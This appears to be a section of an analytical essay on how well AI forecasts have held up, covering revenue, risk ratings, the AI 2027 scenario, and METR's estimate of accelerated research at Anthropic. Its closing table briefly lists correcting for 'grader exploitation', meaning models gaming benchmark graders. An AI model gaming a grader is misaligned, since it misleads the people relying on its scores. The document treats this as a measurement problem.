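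Driving requires extreme reliability. A car that needs human help once every 10,000 miles would complete 99.9% of ten-mile trips on its own, a nearly perfect benchmark score. A fleet making a million such trips a day would still need help about a thousand times daily.

But by spring 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, so a forecast that driverless cars would never work would also have been wrong. The early forecasts should have allowed for a long delay, and METR's later estimate that Tesla's system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year suggests that they should also have assumed slower progress.

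Experts made the same kind of error in controlled trials, overestimating how much AI would speed up the developers in METR's study and help novices in the laboratory.

### Revenue and biological risk

In the AI Digest survey, people who were unusually optimistic about AI underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

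About half of this error came from an outdated starting figure and had nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI put the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The result was 1.9 times the forecast. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of about 1.36, and faster growth than forecasters expected accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

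Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A forecaster who had continued the 2024 rate from the correct starting figure would have predicted about $20 billion.

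The same respondents overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Raising all their real-world forecasts would have corrected the first error and made this one worse.

The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. The rating change is weaker evidence than the revenue result, because the rating records a company's judgement, and a company may raise it as a precaution. The randomised trial with novices found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on performance in the core laboratory tasks.

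One such event is also weak evidence against a 30% forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The survey's other two risk ratings that could be graded, for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, also rose, and the median respondent had given those rises chances of 60% and 65%. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1:

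$$\frac{(1-0.6)^2 + (1-0.3)^2 + (1-0.65)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts therefore did no better than chance on these questions, though three ratings from one company are a very small test.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in dated steps how AI might automate its own development by the end of 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario was faster than their central forecasts from the start.

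*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that events were moving overall at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Their group raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

The February figure depended on the method of combining the predictions. Averages across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. Because the authors were less certain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself, they preferred the category averages.

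The results for individual predictions are more useful for judging a discount. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. A forecaster who had expected revenue to fall short because scores had would have been wrong.

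Uplift was far behind the forecast, at only 17% of the predicted level by one critic's calculation from the group's figures. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) argued that this grade might be too harsh. The project had estimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published its first developer trial, and later decided that the estimate was too high. It thought uplift had only reached that estimated starting level by late 2025.

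Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but researchers later find that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.2. Measured against the scenario's levels, there was no progress, because uplift ended the year where the scenario began. But uplift grew by 0.15, which is 75% of the predicted 0.2. A forecaster who treated the whole shortfall as slow growth would discount the trend, even though most of the error was in the starting level.

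*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and estimated that progress was about one month behind schedule. A one-month lag after six months is a pace of about 83%, so the two assessments disagree less than their tone suggests.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

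The scenario's authors lengthened their forecasts during 2025 and shortened them sharply in 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks from the dates alone, because replacing a company's researchers is harder than replacing its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

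New data caused only some of the April change. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 after METR published new results. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

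The revisions show how uncertain the forecasts were, but not which forecast was right, because none of these milestones has been reached or missed.

### A field check at Anthropic

METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled comes closer to a real test, because several people had published expectations of how much AI would speed up research. METR spent 11 weeks on the estimate, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

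If the estimate is right, most outside forecasters expected too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February it had been one of the measures furthest behind.

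Whether those forecasts were accurate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analytical choices gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With other developers' models included, AI's contribution was only about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. If the overall acceleration was 1.1 times, Greenblatt's forecast would have been slightly too high.

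Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides a way to compare the result with what staff report about their own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation starts from the fact that progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, an overall acceleration of $a$ requires software to improve $s$ times as fast:

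$$a = \frac{s + 1}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 2a - 1$$

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of software progress. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and speeding up software progress by a factor of $s$ requires a labour uplift of $s^2$. Doubling the overall rate of progress in this model requires software progress to triple, which takes a labour uplift of 9. The overall acceleration of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI requires an uplift of about 5.8, and an acceleration of 1.3 requires only 2.6.

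Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. That figure agrees well with METR's main estimate but would be more than four times too high if the true acceleration due to AI were 1.3. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell which comparison is right.

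METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration in the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

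METR's assessment is only partly a check on real-world capability, because it measured the results of Anthropic's research mainly by benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other reasons METR thought its estimate could be wrong. The earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks were also close to saturation, which could hide some of the acceleration.

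### Why the record is thin

Few forecasts of real-world results have reached their deadline. The AI Digest survey had 11 questions, and only two, on revenue and public concern, measured effects outside AI companies' tests and risk ratings. A grader would need about 35 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time from one whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time. AI questions are rarely independent, because one strong new model can raise the scores on all five benchmarks at once. Five correct answers may therefore reflect a single good guess.

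Most forecasters also don't publish the discount separately. Suppose someone predicts that a model will pass 80% of a benchmark's tasks and that half of its passing work will be usable, which gives a forecast of 40%. If the model passes only 60% but two-thirds of the passing work is usable, the result is also 40%. The final forecast is right although both parts are wrong, and only a forecaster who recorded both parts can learn from the errors.

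Hindsight makes forecasts harder to judge fairly. People remember Hinton's prediction because it failed visibly, but they pay little attention to cautious forecasts from 2016 that were equally wrong. After METR published its assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that the acceleration had been obvious. That may be true, but we can grade a forecast only if it was recorded in advance as a number, as Greenblatt's was.

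Many forecasters also grade themselves. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped to write Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, rates 33 of its own 69 predictions correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Publishing the failures is good practice, but a 48% success rate means little without a probability for each prediction, because a forecaster can raise the rate by predicting things that are almost certain to happen.

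Some of the evidence used to grade the forecasts is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey in which Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up, partly because of its small sample and its framing of the questions. METR (2026) ran its own survey that month and found reasons to doubt the size of the gains participants reported. At the median, participants said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The benefit, which is the multiplier minus 1, had therefore more than tripled in a year, but they expected it to grow by only half in the next. If it grew at the previous year's rate instead, the multiplier would reach about 4.3. A repeat of the survey in March 2027 could test the participants' forecast, although it would still rely on people's judgement of their own work.

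### Correction methods and their records

For most corrections, no one has published a forecast using the correction and then checked its accuracy against a real-world result. The table includes backtests and partial evidence where they exist.

| Method | What it corrects | Data it needs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Shortcuts | Scores with part of each question removed | None |
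| Fresh copy of the test | Contamination and overuse | New questions of equal difficulty, run on old and new models | None for forecasts; on ImageNet, progress was about the same on old and new images |
| Grader-error formula | Wrong passes and wrong failures | Error rates from a random sample of answers | None; it gave an impossible 106% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Failing or discarding exploited runs | Grader exploitation | Reviewed logs of all runs | None |
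| Conversion factor | Passing work that people would reject | Blind human review | None for later models |
| Level discount | A constant lab-to-field gap | Benchmark and field results from the same date | No graded forecasts; seven months of OpenAI's records fit a constant gap |
| Trend discount | A widening gap | Benchmark and field results for several generations of models | None |
| Pooling benchmarks | Faults in single benchmarks | Many models' scores on many tests | Typical backtest error of 8.2 points, against 12.5 from dates alone; none for real-world results |
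| Adding time for missing abilities | Skills the benchmark leaves out | An estimate of each gap | No milestone resolved; Redwood Research's author expected a related gap to be fourfold, and it was about twentyfold |
| Extrapolating uplift | The gap between scores and useful work | Repeated trials or surveys | *AI 2027* expected too much in 2025; most forecasters expected too little research speed-up in 2026, if METR is right |
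| Extrapolating revenue | The gap between scores and what customers will pay for | Company revenue | For 2025, the survey was 47% too low and *AI 2027* about 10% too low |
| Adjusting by judgement | Unknown errors | No set data | No milestone resolved; Lifland's later date looked better in August 2026 but too late by November |
| Rescaling by past pace | A scenario that runs too fast or too slow | Dated predictions | No milestone resolved; the estimated pace rose from 65% to 70–90% in six months |
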